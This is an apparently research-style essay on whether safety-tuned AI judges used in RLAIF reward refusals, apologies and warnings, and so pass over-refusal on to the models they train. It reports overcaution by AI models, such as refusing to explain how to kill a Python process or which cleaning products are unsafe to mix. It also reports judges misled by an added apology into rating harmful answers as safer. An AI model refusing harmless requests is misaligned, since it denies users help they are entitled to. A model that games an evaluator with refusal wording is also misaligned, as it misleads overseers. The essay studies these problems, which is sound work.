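# Whether safety-tuned AI judges pass their own caution on to the models they help train

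## How AI judges label preferences, and the claim that they pass on caution

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one language model, the judge, replaces a person in deciding which of two responses is better, and another model, the student, learns from those decisions. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that a human preference label costs about a dollar or more and an AI label costs under a cent. But many judges are general-purpose assistants whose developers trained them to refuse harmful requests and attach warnings to sensitive answers. Some researchers suspect that such judges reward the same habits in their students, even when the request is harmless and the caution helps nobody.

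### From a preference pair to a reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks one response as better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of chatbot answers. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised the user to check a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer, but the label doesn't record why. The user may have valued only the correct name or the warning as well, and training on the pair can reinforce both.

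Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns many such pairs into a training signal. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example conversations to follow instructions. They then collect preference pairs from people and fit a reward model to them. The reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number, r(x, y), for response y to prompt x. Finally, the student generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

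The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, links these scores to choices. It gives the probability that response A beats response B as

P(A beats B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing scores whose predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Only the differences between scores affect these probabilities, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing. The scores therefore show which responses tend to be preferred over others, but they contain no absolute standard of how cautious a response should be.

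Reinforcement learning also exploits the reward model's mistakes, so developers subtract a penalty when the student drifts from a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model it started as. The penalty is a weight τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities have moved. As Liu and colleagues show, the best student under this objective has a simple form:

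π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/τ)

Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives to response y, and π* is the probability after ideal training. The smaller τ is, the more a given reward difference shifts π* away from π_ref.

### Putting a model in the labeller's place

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced RLAIF in *Constitutional AI*, where a model compares responses against written principles. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared the method directly with human labelling in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Their judge received instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, and then a text with two candidate responses. They normalised the probabilities the judge gave to the tokens "1" and "2" to get a soft label, such as 0.6 to 0.4. Judges, especially small ones, can favour a response because of its position, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and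 averaged the results.

The RLAIF and RLHF students performed about equally well on summarization and helpful dialogue. Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF student's summaries to those of the model that had only been fine-tuned 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the RLHF student. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. On harmless dialogue, people rated 88% of the RLAIF student's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the RLHF student. That gap is hard to interpret, because a student that refused every request would score close to 100%.

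Liu and colleagues write the swap as replacing a human probability of preferring A to B with an AI probability. The rest of the pipeline stays the same, but the type of error changes. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic preference data is the reverse. Disagreements among people partly cancel over thousands of labels, but a well-fitted reward model will reproduce a leaning that the judge shows on every pair.

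A judge's verdicts can enter training in three ways. The standard way is to fit a reward model to the judge's labels and then train the model against it, as in RLHF. The reward model extends the patterns in those labels, good or bad, to responses the judge never labeled.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best student expresses the reward as τ · log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, which leaves a loss that developers can minimise on the pairs themselves:

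−log σ(β[log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x))])

Here y_w is the response the judge chose, y_l is the one it rejected, and β is the same quantity as τ. Minimising the loss raises the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's, compared with that ratio under the reference model.

Developers can also use the judge's score directly as the reward. In the version that Lee and colleagues tested, the judge rates a single response from 1 to 10 instead of comparing two. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each and rescaled to between −1 and 1. A bias toward caution would show up as a generous score for a refusal, and it would affect the reward for every new response throughout training.

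### How safety tuning produces refusals and warnings

The simplest form of safety tuning is fine-tuning a model on harmful prompts paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes doing this to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, using toxic prompts from a public dataset and refusals written by GPT-4o. The tuned models withstood more than 90% of harmful prompts, but they also began to refuse harmless prompts that looked toxic, at rates above 20%. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal.

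Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, studied Llama-2-7B-Chat to find out why models refuse harmless prompts that sound risky. At layer 13, the model's internal representations of these prompts were visibly separate from those of harmful prompts, but the two increasingly overlapped in deeper layers. The researchers also compared gradients, the changes each training example would make to the model's parameters. Harmful prompts produced very similar gradients, which add up in a few directions that favour refusing risky-sounding harmless prompts over answering them. The model can therefore still tend to refuse such prompts even when the training data pairs them with proper answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) adds behavioural evidence that models reject harmless queries more often the closer those queries are in meaning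 to the cues that set off refusals.

The usual example comes from programming, where "killing" a process means stopping a running program. Lambert quotes an early chat model that declined to help harm Linux processes "or any other living being".

Caution also has milder forms. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, distinguishes ethical refusals, which cite harm, law or morality, from technical refusals, which cite a limit on what the model knows or can do. Both differ from disclaimers, which attach a warning to an answer. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) gives an example of several of these forms, using versions of Llama-2-7B tuned on safety data in which a varying share of the examples reflected on the request before responding. Each version was asked how to kill a Python process. When none of the examples included reflection, the model refused, citing illegal or harmful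 activities. When half did, it advised against killing processes in general and suggested a restart. When all did, it named the command.

Safety-tuned models therefore differ widely in how often they refuse harmless prompts, a failure called over-refusal. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and found over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts and Qwen-2.5-7B only 0.80%, though both complied with fewer than 1% of the harmful ones. Across all the models, the rate of over-refusal was practically uncorrelated with the rate of compliance with harmful prompts (r = −0.032). According to Lambert, over-refusal has become less prominent since 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports very low over-refusal rates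 for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. However, on cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 over-refused more than its predecessor, though it also refused malicious requests more reliably.

These figures don't establish how a model behaves as a judge. A model that rarely refuses harmless requests may still rate other models' refusals generously, because writing a response and comparing two are different tasks.

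### One pair, worked through

The following pair is invented, as are the probabilities.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Request | Which household cleaning products become dangerous when mixed? |
| Cautious response | I can't help with combining chemicals, because the result could injure you or others. Please consult a professional. |
| Direct response | Keep bleach away from ammonia and from acids such as vinegar. Either mixture gives off toxic gas. If it happens, leave the room and get fresh air. |
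| Judge's verdict | Cautious response, with probability 0.7, because it "avoids information that someone could misuse". |

Suppose only 20 people in 100 would have chosen the cautious response. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the judge's label gives that response a reward lead of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, while the people's choices give it a deficit of 1.39. Suppose also that the student can give only these two responses, starts out equally likely to give either, and is trained with τ set at 0.5. Ideal training would then make it give the cautious response 84% of the time if trained on the judge's label, and 6% of the time if trained on the people's choices.

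The 84% is higher than the judge's own 70%. Whenever τ is below 1, the optimum amplifies any leaning in the labels within a single round of training, whether the labels come from an AI judge or from people. A finite training run may not reach that optimum.

### The inheritance claim

Pasch warns of a "structural feedback loop" in which models' preferences shape how later models behave more than users' expectations do, though Pasch did not observe any training. The same worry led Al Hasan and Biswas to take their two judges from different model families, to reduce "circular bias from shared safety calibration". The inheritance claim has four premises.

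1. Safety-tuned judges favour cautious responses more than the people they stand in for.
2. The judges' own safety training is the reason.
3. The judges' labels carry the preference into the student.
4. Repeated rounds of judging and training make it grow.

To show that AI judges favour caution more than people do, researchers need to have both rate the same pairs of answers, and to count refusals, disclaimers and ordinary answers separately. Counting how often a judge picks refusals is not enough, because refusal is sometimes the right response and people sometimes pick it too. Researchers also need to control for length and tone, since a judge may just favour long or formal answers.

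The premise that safety training causes a judge's caution is harder to test, because it requires judges that differ only in their safety training. Ideally, these would be a safety-tuned and a helpful-only version of one base model, where helpful-only means trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Comparing a Llama judge with a GPT judge cannot isolate the effect of safety training, because the two also differ in pretraining, which is a serious rival explanation. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces systematic value differences between reward models to their base models, and the differences persisted when the researchers controlled for the source and quantity of preference data. If a judge's caution comes from pretraining, students can still pick it up, but switching to a helpful-only judge will not remove it.

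The obvious way to test whether judges pass on their caution is to train identical student models on the same response pairs, changing only who labels them. The evaluation afterwards must include both harmful and harmless requests, because a student that refuses more harmful ones has learned what its developers wanted. A null result would be hard to interpret if no pair contrasted a cautious response with a direct one, because the judge's preference for caution could not then affect the labels.

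Showing that caution grows requires several rounds of training, in which the student from one round supplies responses or verdicts for the next, and a measure of refusal that stays the same throughout. A bias that appears in the first round and then holds steady would be evidence that judges pass on caution, but not that it grows. This set-up is realistic enough, because in one experiment Lee and colleagues used the same model checkpoint as the judge and as the student's starting point.

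### Caution from the principles or from people

A student model can become over-cautious even if its judge has no bias toward caution. The judge may be faithfully applying a principle that asks for too much caution, in which case the fault lies with whoever wrote the principle. Bai and colleagues found that over-trained students became harsh and fell back on boilerplate, and that rewording the principles to discourage over-reactive choices seemed to help. Varying the wording while keeping the same judge would separate this explanation from the claim that students inherit the judge's own caution.

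People can reward caution as well. Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers in Anthropic's earlier RLHF work favoured evasive replies to harmful prompts, and the assistant learned to be evasive without an AI judge. Those workers had been told to choose the more harmless response. For later comparisons, the researchers told workers to prefer a thoughtful reply over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The human baseline in the first premise therefore depends on who the people are and what they have been told. A judge could look lenient towards refusals compared with ordinary chatbot users, but unremarkable compared with paid labellers told to pick the safest answer.

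## How judges rate refusals compared with people

The most direct evidence that AI judges favour caution more than people do comes from Pasch, who had two models judge comparisons that people had already voted on. The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, read responses from two unnamed models, and pick the better one or declare a tie.

### The Chatbot Arena comparison

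Pasch started with 57,477 comparisons and kept the 49,938 that consisted of a single request and two responses. In longer conversations users may change their aims or try to get around a model's safeguards, which makes their votes harder to interpret. Pasch trained a classifier on 3,500 hand-labelled responses, reaching 88% accuracy, and used it to sort the responses into five classes: ordinary answers, ethical refusals, technical refusals, ethical disclaimers and technical disclaimers. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B then judged the same pairs under a standard prompt that allowed ties.

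The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each class won, lost and tied.

| Response class | Responses | Users (win / loss / tie) | GPT-4o (win / loss / tie) | Llama 3 70B (win / loss / tie) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36 / 33 / 31 | 46 / 44 / 9 | 50 / 47 / 3 |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38 / 34 / 28 | 46 / 46 / 8 | 49 / 49 / 2 |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30 / 39 / 31 | 43 / 48 / 9 | 44 / 53 / 3 |
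| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8 / 51 / 41 | 31 / 50 / 19 | 27 / 58 / 15 |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16 / 46 / 39 | 27 / 59 / 14 | 24 / 66 / 9 |

Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons when users rated them, 31% when GPT-4o did and 27% when Llama did. Part of this gap comes from ties, which users declared far more often than the AI judges did. With ties excluded, ethical refusals won 14% of comparisons rated by users, 38% of those rated by GPT-4o and 32% of those rated by Llama. The corresponding figures for technical refusals are 26%, 31% and 27%. The AI judges were therefore much more lenient than users towards ethical refusals, but only slightly more lenient towards technical ones.

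Leaving ties out can also skew the comparison when both responses refuse. A user may well call that a tie, while a judge that tends to avoid ties picks one of the two. Each such verdict adds one win and one loss for refusals, which pulls their win share towards 50% even if the judge doesn't favour refusing.

Pasch's regressions estimate how much each class changes a response's chances of winning and losing, compared with an ordinary answer. They control for the response's length, its similarity to the request, and the same features of the opposing response, including whether it refused. Controlling for length matters because refusals are usually short and all three evaluators favoured longer responses. One standard deviation of extra length raised the chance of winning by 11 percentage points with users, 6 with GPT-4o and 14 with Llama.

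| Effect compared with an ordinary answer, in percentage points | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal: chance of winning | −32 | −12 | −23 |
| Technical refusal: chance of winning | −20 | −20 | −29 |
| Ethical refusal: wins minus losses | −59 | −18 | −39 |
| Technical refusal: wins minus losses | −35 | −37 | −55 |

Users penalised ethical refusals 12 points more than technical ones, while GPT-4o penalised them 8 points less and Llama 6 points less. The last two rows subtract the effect on losses from the effect on wins. Breaking ties at random would not change this measure, because it adds wins and losses equally, and the gap between users and judges on ethical refusals is still large. On technical refusals, GPT-4o matches users closely and Llama is harsher than they are, so neither judge favours refusals in general.

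Both judges still preferred ordinary answers to refusals. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the win-loss ratios correspond to an average reward deficit for ethical refusals of about 1.85 with users' votes, 0.48 with GPT-4o's verdicts and 0.76 with Llama's. These figures are rough because the opponents include other refusals. They suggest that a student trained on either judge's verdicts would, on average, still learn to avoid ethical refusals, but the training signal against them would be weaker than with users' votes. Either judge may still prefer the refusal on particular requests.

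Users and AI judges don't differ as much over disclaimers as they do over refusals. Responses with ethical disclaimers won 53% of the comparisons that users judged, leaving out ties, and 50% of those judged by each AI model. In the regressions, disclaimers of either kind lowered a response's chance of winning by 6 to 9 percentage points with users, 5 to 6 with GPT-4o and 11 to 12 with Llama. So the leniency that Pasch calls "moderation bias" applies to whole refusals on ethical grounds rather than disclaimers, though particular wording, such as an apology, could still sway a verdict.

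A more serious limitation than the study's arithmetic is that Pasch did not separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so the 2,655 ethical refusals include both sensible refusals and over-refusals in unknown proportions. The judge also compares two responses, so it may pick a refusal because it favors refusals or because the other response gave dangerous instructions. Technical refusals don't control for this, because they tend to answer a different kind of request, where the other response is more likely to be wrong than harmful.

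The gap would also affect few labels in a general-purpose dataset. Ethical refusals made up 2.6% of the responses, so at most about 5% of the pairs contained one. The share could be far higher in a dataset built from sensitive requests.

### Different ways of declining

Arena refusals differ in wording, length and the requests they answer. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled for these differences by writing several responses to the same question. They used 20 neutral questions, such as how vaccines work, and gave each one a benign and a malicious motive. For the vaccine question, the benign motive was a medical student's assignment, and the malicious one was a speech falsely claiming that vaccines are ineffective.

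GPT-4o wrote five responses to each question:

- a direct refusal, with no explanation
- a refusal that gives a reason
- a redirection, which declines but offers related information
- partial compliance, which gives general information without usable detail and doesn't mention that anything is missing
- full compliance

The researchers recruited 480 participants in the United States, who played the assigned roles and each rated eight responses on seven-point scales. Estimated satisfaction was 5.5 for full compliance. Participants liked partial compliance best of the four ways of declining, with a score of 4.1, compared with 2.8 for both redirections and refusals with a reason, and 2.1 for direct refusals.

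The researchers then had five reward models and a GPT-4o judge score the same five kinds of response. They used 45 neutral questions, including the 20 from the user study, and 440 queries from CASE-Bench, a dataset of requests that sound harmful but can be harmless in context. The evaluators often ranked partial compliance last among the ways of declining. Several ranked direct refusals first when the motive was malicious.

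This looks like a preference for caution, but partial compliance is hard to interpret because it can be rated low for other reasons. Zheng and colleagues describe such a response as "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". An evaluator may mark it down as a poor answer, while a participant who doesn't notice the missing detail is satisfied. Pasch's classifier would probably have counted most such responses as ordinary answers, since they contain no refusal or warning. In both studies, models and people rate caution differently, but the studies measure different things.

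The reward models also differed from one another. On the harmful-sounding queries, QRM-Gemma-2-27B and a reward model from the Tulu family ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while others placed it lower. On the neutral questions, most evaluators favoured full and partial compliance when the stated motive was benign, and direct refusals and refusals with a reason when it was malicious. A developer's choice of reward model could make the student trained on it more cautious or less cautious.

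Participants' reactions to motive are harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues conclude that people in malicious roles reacted more negatively to refusals, but their regression can't isolate that effect. The chatbot refused only the malicious requests in one group of participants and only the benign ones in the other, so motive and refusal together determine the group. Because the regression treats all three as separate influences, its individual coefficients aren't meaningful; only their sums are. Those sums put the ethical rating of a direct refusal about one point higher when the request was malicious than when it was benign, as one would expect if people care about harm. Even so, participants rated full compliance with malicious requests about 1.7 points higher than direct refusal of them. Complying did no obvious damage, since the underlying questions were harmless and the researchers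 had screened the responses for harmful content.

### Which people the judge stands in for

Arena users rate responses to their own requests, while a model judge rates responses to someone else's request and loses nothing if the answer is a refusal. Pasch's comparison therefore changes both whether the rater is a person and whether the rater made the request. People rating responses to someone else's request might also show some of this leniency toward refusals.

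Arena users are also a self-selected group. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, model them as choosing both whether to send a risky prompt and which response they prefer. Most of the people who vote against ethical refusals sent the kind of request that models refuse. Their votes are good evidence of what they want, but a developer may have meant to serve a different group of people.

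Users' dislike of refusals also varies a good deal when researchers measure behavior instead of votes. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used chat logs to estimate whether a refusal makes people less likely to send another message. Models sample responses at random, so the same request sometimes gets a refusal and sometimes an answer. Comparing near-identical requests with different outcomes helps separate the effect of the refusal from that of the request.

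Kireyev obtained precise enough estimates for 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear effect. Simple comparisons often exaggerated the effect, because refusals are more common on risky prompts and people who send those are less likely to continue anyway. For the chatbot Koala-13b, a raw gap of 21 points shrank to 3 after adjustment.

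Kireyev notes that Pasch made no such causal adjustment. This objection has less force against the gap between users and judges, because both Arena responses answer the same request, and users and judges evaluate the same pairs. It does matter for anyone who treats the size of the users' penalty for refusals as fixed. GPT-4o lost 7.6 points of continued use per refusal in ordinary traffic but only 2.9 in a sample weighted towards risky prompts. A judge could match users in one sample and still look too lenient or too strict compared with users in the other.

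People's ratings also depend on what researchers ask them to rate. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study rated refusals that gave a reason 2.7 points below full compliance on satisfaction, but only 1.5 points below it on ethical appropriateness. The GPT-4o judge was instructed to give a single score covering appropriateness, helpfulness and the balance between safety and usefulness. If people had received those instructions, their ratings might have been closer to the judge's.

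User satisfaction is a doubtful measure of whether a model should have answered. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 participants a mixture of correct answers, false answers and, in most conditions, refusals. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, but they preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. These were technical refusals, so the result is not direct evidence about ethical ones. But it gives reason to doubt that a judge is working well whenever it agrees with users. GPT-4o penalizes technical refusals about as much as users do, which may mean that it also rates an unreliable answer above none.

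### When a judge may be right to prefer the refusal

Pasch takes no position on whether users or judges are right. Refusals can protect vulnerable users, such as minors, and can reflect a platform's legal responsibilities, even when they irritate the person asking. On this view, a judge that rates refusals more highly than users do has learned what its developers intended.

The argument is strong when an answer could harm someone other than the user. A man who asks how to track his former partner's phone will not vote for a refusal, and the partner has no vote. A student model trained on his preference would learn to help him. In such cases it helps that the judge is not the user, and a developer who adjusted the judge to match Arena votes would make the student worse.

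The argument is weak for harmless requests, because refusing them protects nobody. A judge would teach over-refusal only if it gave every ethical refusal some extra credit, including a refusal to explain how to kill a Python process. Another judge might prefer refusals only where an answer would be dangerous. The Arena figures are consistent with either judge, because they average over harmful and harmless requests.

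Some evidence suggests that both people and evaluators take the request into account when rating refusals. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025), an earlier study of Arena votes, found that users penalised ethical refusals less when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and fitted the request. The reward models in Zheng and colleagues' study likewise shifted towards refusals when shown a malicious motive. But a judge that is sensitive to harm may still disagree with people about which requests should be refused.

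*Blind Refusal* (2026), which tested whether models help users get around unjust or absurd rules, gives one reason to think that judges may see harm too often. The study compared its judge with two human reviewers on 200 cases. The judge agreed with the reviewers almost perfectly on whether a response helped, deflected or refused, with Cohen's kappa values of 0.89 and 0.93 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). On whether harm was present, kappa fell to 0.56 and 0.50, and the judge found harm more often than the reviewers did. A judge with that tendency would consider a refusal justified in more cases. However, the study checked only one judge and did not ask it to choose between responses.

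Researchers can't always use their own labels to decide who is right. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes an error in RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models. The prompt asks for a script for an episode of *Game of Thrones*. The response marked as correct refuses on copyright grounds, while one of the responses marked as wrong is a short piece of fan fiction. A reward model that prefers the fan fiction loses a point for safety, so this item rewards over-refusal. The audit flagged only six items in the safety subset, so the problem may be small.

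Human judgments don't clearly separate justified refusals from unjustified ones either. In a user study, *ORFuzz* (2025) found that existing over-refusal datasets differed significantly from human evaluators' judgments, and that people's judgments of over-refusal were subjective. Sorting Pasch's refusals into these two groups would therefore need several raters per request, with disputed cases reported separately.

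### Third-party raters and newer judges

No published study appears to have repeated Pasch's comparison using judges from 2026, or to have shown the Arena pairs to people who did not write the requests. The first version of Pasch's earlier study had already reported a smaller refusal penalty under AI judges, but this isn't independent support because it comes from the same author and platform.

The closest recent work with third-party raters concerns a different task, mainly classifying requests as safe or unsafe under a written policy. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with human safety labels, mostly from professional annotators. When the researchers changed the policy, for instance to allow a normally forbidden topic, the judges largely kept drawing the line between safe and unsafe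 where they had before.

This finding makes it plausible that newer judges apply their own standard of caution when comparing responses, regardless of their instructions. It doesn't show that this standard is stricter than people's. A judge can also call a request unsafe and still prefer a careful answer to a refusal.

GPT-5.1, a recent judge, agreed well with third-party raters on the narrower question of which training methods produce more unwarranted refusals. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, GPT-5.1 and three human annotators assessed the same responses from models trained in three different ways. The annotators found unwarranted refusals in 21.5%, 15.0% and 10.0% of the responses, and GPT-5.1 ranked the three methods in the same order. However, the evaluators were explicitly asked to identify unwarranted refusals, and the comparison was between whole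 methods. A judge could agree with people on this ranking and still slightly favour refusals when asked simply to pick the better of two responses.

General tests of judge bias haven't filled the gap. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measures 12 biases, including those towards length, authority and position, but has no separate category for refusals. A developer could therefore test a judge for all 12 without learning how it rates refusals.

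Judges can also refuse to judge, which complicates any replication on sensitive requests. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another declined none of them. If a judge tends to withhold verdicts on the most sensitive requests, the remaining verdicts will misrepresent how it treats refusals. Missing verdicts are unlikely to have distorted Pasch's results much, since the GPT-4o regressions include all but 38 of the 49,938 comparisons.

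A replication would also need current refusals. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models fully or partly complied 21% of the time. Most models justified their refusals mainly on ethical grounds, often by presenting the request as wrong, and Arena users penalised this kind of refusal most. But the refusals also commonly offered or supplied a safer alternative. Pasch's classes don't distinguish refusals that include such help, so it isn't clear whether the gap between users and judges would be wider or narrower for the refusals that models write now.

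## Whether apologies, warnings and hedges sway the verdict

A typical refusal on Chatbot Arena withholds what the user asked for and adds cautious wording, such as an apology, a warning or a remark about what an AI should do. Real responses seldom contain one without the other, so Pasch's figures don't show whether the judges were lenient towards the decision to refuse or only towards the way models phrase it.

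A judge that rewards cautious conduct teaches its student to withhold more, while one that rewards cautious wording could teach its student to apologise and then answer anyway. If the request is harmless, the apology only adds a sentence to read, but if the request is harmful, the user gets the dangerous content and the judge still counts the response as safe.

### The same answer with an apology

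In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) changed the wording around each response while keeping its content fixed. They tested 11 judges from five model families. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse material, and the researchers grouped responses from several language models into 2,303 pairs.

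In one test, the judge compared a response with a copy that was identical except for an added opening sentence, "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." In one example, the request is for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, and both versions supply them. The judge had to choose the safer version or declare a tie. The researchers treat a tie as the correct verdict because the apology removes nothing from the answer.

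Each judge's score is its net win rate, the percentage of comparisons the apologetic version won minus the percentage the original won. Ties count for neither side. A score of 100 means the judge always chose the apology, and −100 means it always chose the original. A score of 0 can mean the judge called every pair a tie, or that it mistakenly chose each version equally often.

The score gives only a range for the underlying percentages. GPT-4 Turbo scored 97, so it chose the apologetic version at least 97% of the time. Claude 3 Sonnet's 46 could mean anything from 46% wins and no losses to 73% wins and 27% losses.

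| Judge | Net win rate of the apology, same response | Change in a model's win rate after adding apologies | Agreement with human safety labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | 68% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 76 | 12 | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | 66% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | 70% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | 5 | 65% |
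| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | 68% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 62% |

Nine of the 11 judges favoured the apology, most of them heavily. Command R Plus recognised nearly all the ties. Command R tended to mark the apology down, but it marked down fake citations almost as much (−48), so it may have been reacting to the added text rather than the apology itself.

The table's second column of figures comes from a more realistic test, which compared responses from two different models. The researchers added the apology to every response from one model and measured how much its win rate changed, then did the same for the other model and averaged the two changes. The largest shift was 15 points, again for GPT-4 Turbo. Rerunning the judges alone changed win rates by at most 0.6 points, so most of these shifts are too large to be that kind of noise.

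The gap between the two tests suggests that judges use the apology mainly as a tie-breaker. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always chose the apologetic response when nothing else distinguished the two, but much less often let the apology outweigh a real difference. Even so, 15 points is a lot for a model that starts at 50% and can gain only 50. Training pairs probably fall between the two tests, because both responses often come from the same student and resemble each other. A stock phrase can decide the label more easily when the responses are more alike.

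The added sentence apologizes and also announces a refusal, which the rest of the response contradicts by answering. The experiment therefore shows the effect of combining a stated refusal with an answer, but not the effect of an apology alone.

### Safer and better are different questions

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked their judges which response was safer, not which was better. They also told the judges not to explain their choices, and gave a worked example in which a wordier version of the same answer counted as a tie. A judge asked to pick the better response might penalise one that says it can't answer and then does, because the response is confused. The score of 97 is therefore a poor guide to how GPT-4 Turbo would label pairs for general helpfulness, but it is more relevant to training pipelines where the judge picks the less harmful response.

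The word "safe" may affect the verdict. Alloula and colleagues hypothesise that training has given judges strong associations with the labels "safe" and "unsafe", and that judges would follow a written policy more closely if the labels were neutral, such as 1 and 2. If so, asking a judge for the safer response leads it to use what it has learned about how safe responses usually look.

The study also lacks the comparison with human judgments that the first premise of the inheritance claim needs. Human annotators labelled the original pairs but not the versions with apologies, so we don't know whether the apologies would have swayed people too. Few people seem likely to call the chemtrail tweets safer because of their first sentence, but that is a guess.

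A judge's agreement with human labels doesn't show whether an apology sways it. Llama 3 70B agreed with the annotators more often than any other judge, yet it had a net win rate of 66 for the apology. Command R Plus, which was almost unaffected by the apology, was one of the two judges that agreed with them least. If most of the safe responses in a test set begin with an apology, a judge can match people's labels by checking only for the apology.

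### Refusal wording as a learned cue

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that judges have learned a correlation between apologies and safe responses, because language models usually apologise when they refuse an unsafe request. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited two datasets used to train safety classifiers and found that refusals of harmful prompts almost always carried a "harmless" label. Developers of general-purpose judges rarely publish their training data, so it isn't clear how far the same pattern extends to those judges.

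Correlation with safe responses doesn't fully explain the results. The researchers also tested two other additions, chosen because they often accompany safe responses. A closing offer to help with something else, which commonly follows a refusal, had little effect on most judges, with net win rates between −17 and 10. Ten of the 11 judges marked down responses with a fake citation, though safe answers about misinformation often cite sources. Either the judges respond to the announcement of a refusal itself, or an apology is a much stronger sign of safety in their training data than the other two additions.

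These figures also describe judges from 2024. In the same study, swapping the order of the responses changed one judge's win rates by 29 points. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that swapping the order hardly changed their verdicts. Judges may also have become less sensitive to apologies, but the paper did not test this.

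In the test closest to this question, researchers rewrote answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. When the better answer was the emotional one, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. These models are a newer kind of judge that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. They were therefore still sensitive to wording in 2026, but in this test emotional wording counted against an answer.

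### Moral warnings

In Pasch's study, the two AI judges were no more favourable than users to moral warnings, which Pasch calls ethical disclaimers. No published study appears to have added a moral warning to an otherwise unchanged answer and asked a judge which version it prefers. Researchers could test this with the design Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant used for apologies, replacing only the opening sentence with a moral warning.

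There is evidence that judges disagree about what a warning achieves. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges answer separate yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it refused, was safe, was helpful and gave warnings. GPT-4o Mini wrote the responses, which included answers to 300 requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. It refused almost none of these requests.

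Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of those answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. The other judges were far less severe. Command A was more likely than the others to rate a response's warnings as sufficient. Its verdicts on warnings were also inconsistent. When the researchers translated the responses into five other languages, those verdicts matched across languages only 70% of the time, compared with 99% for Haiku.

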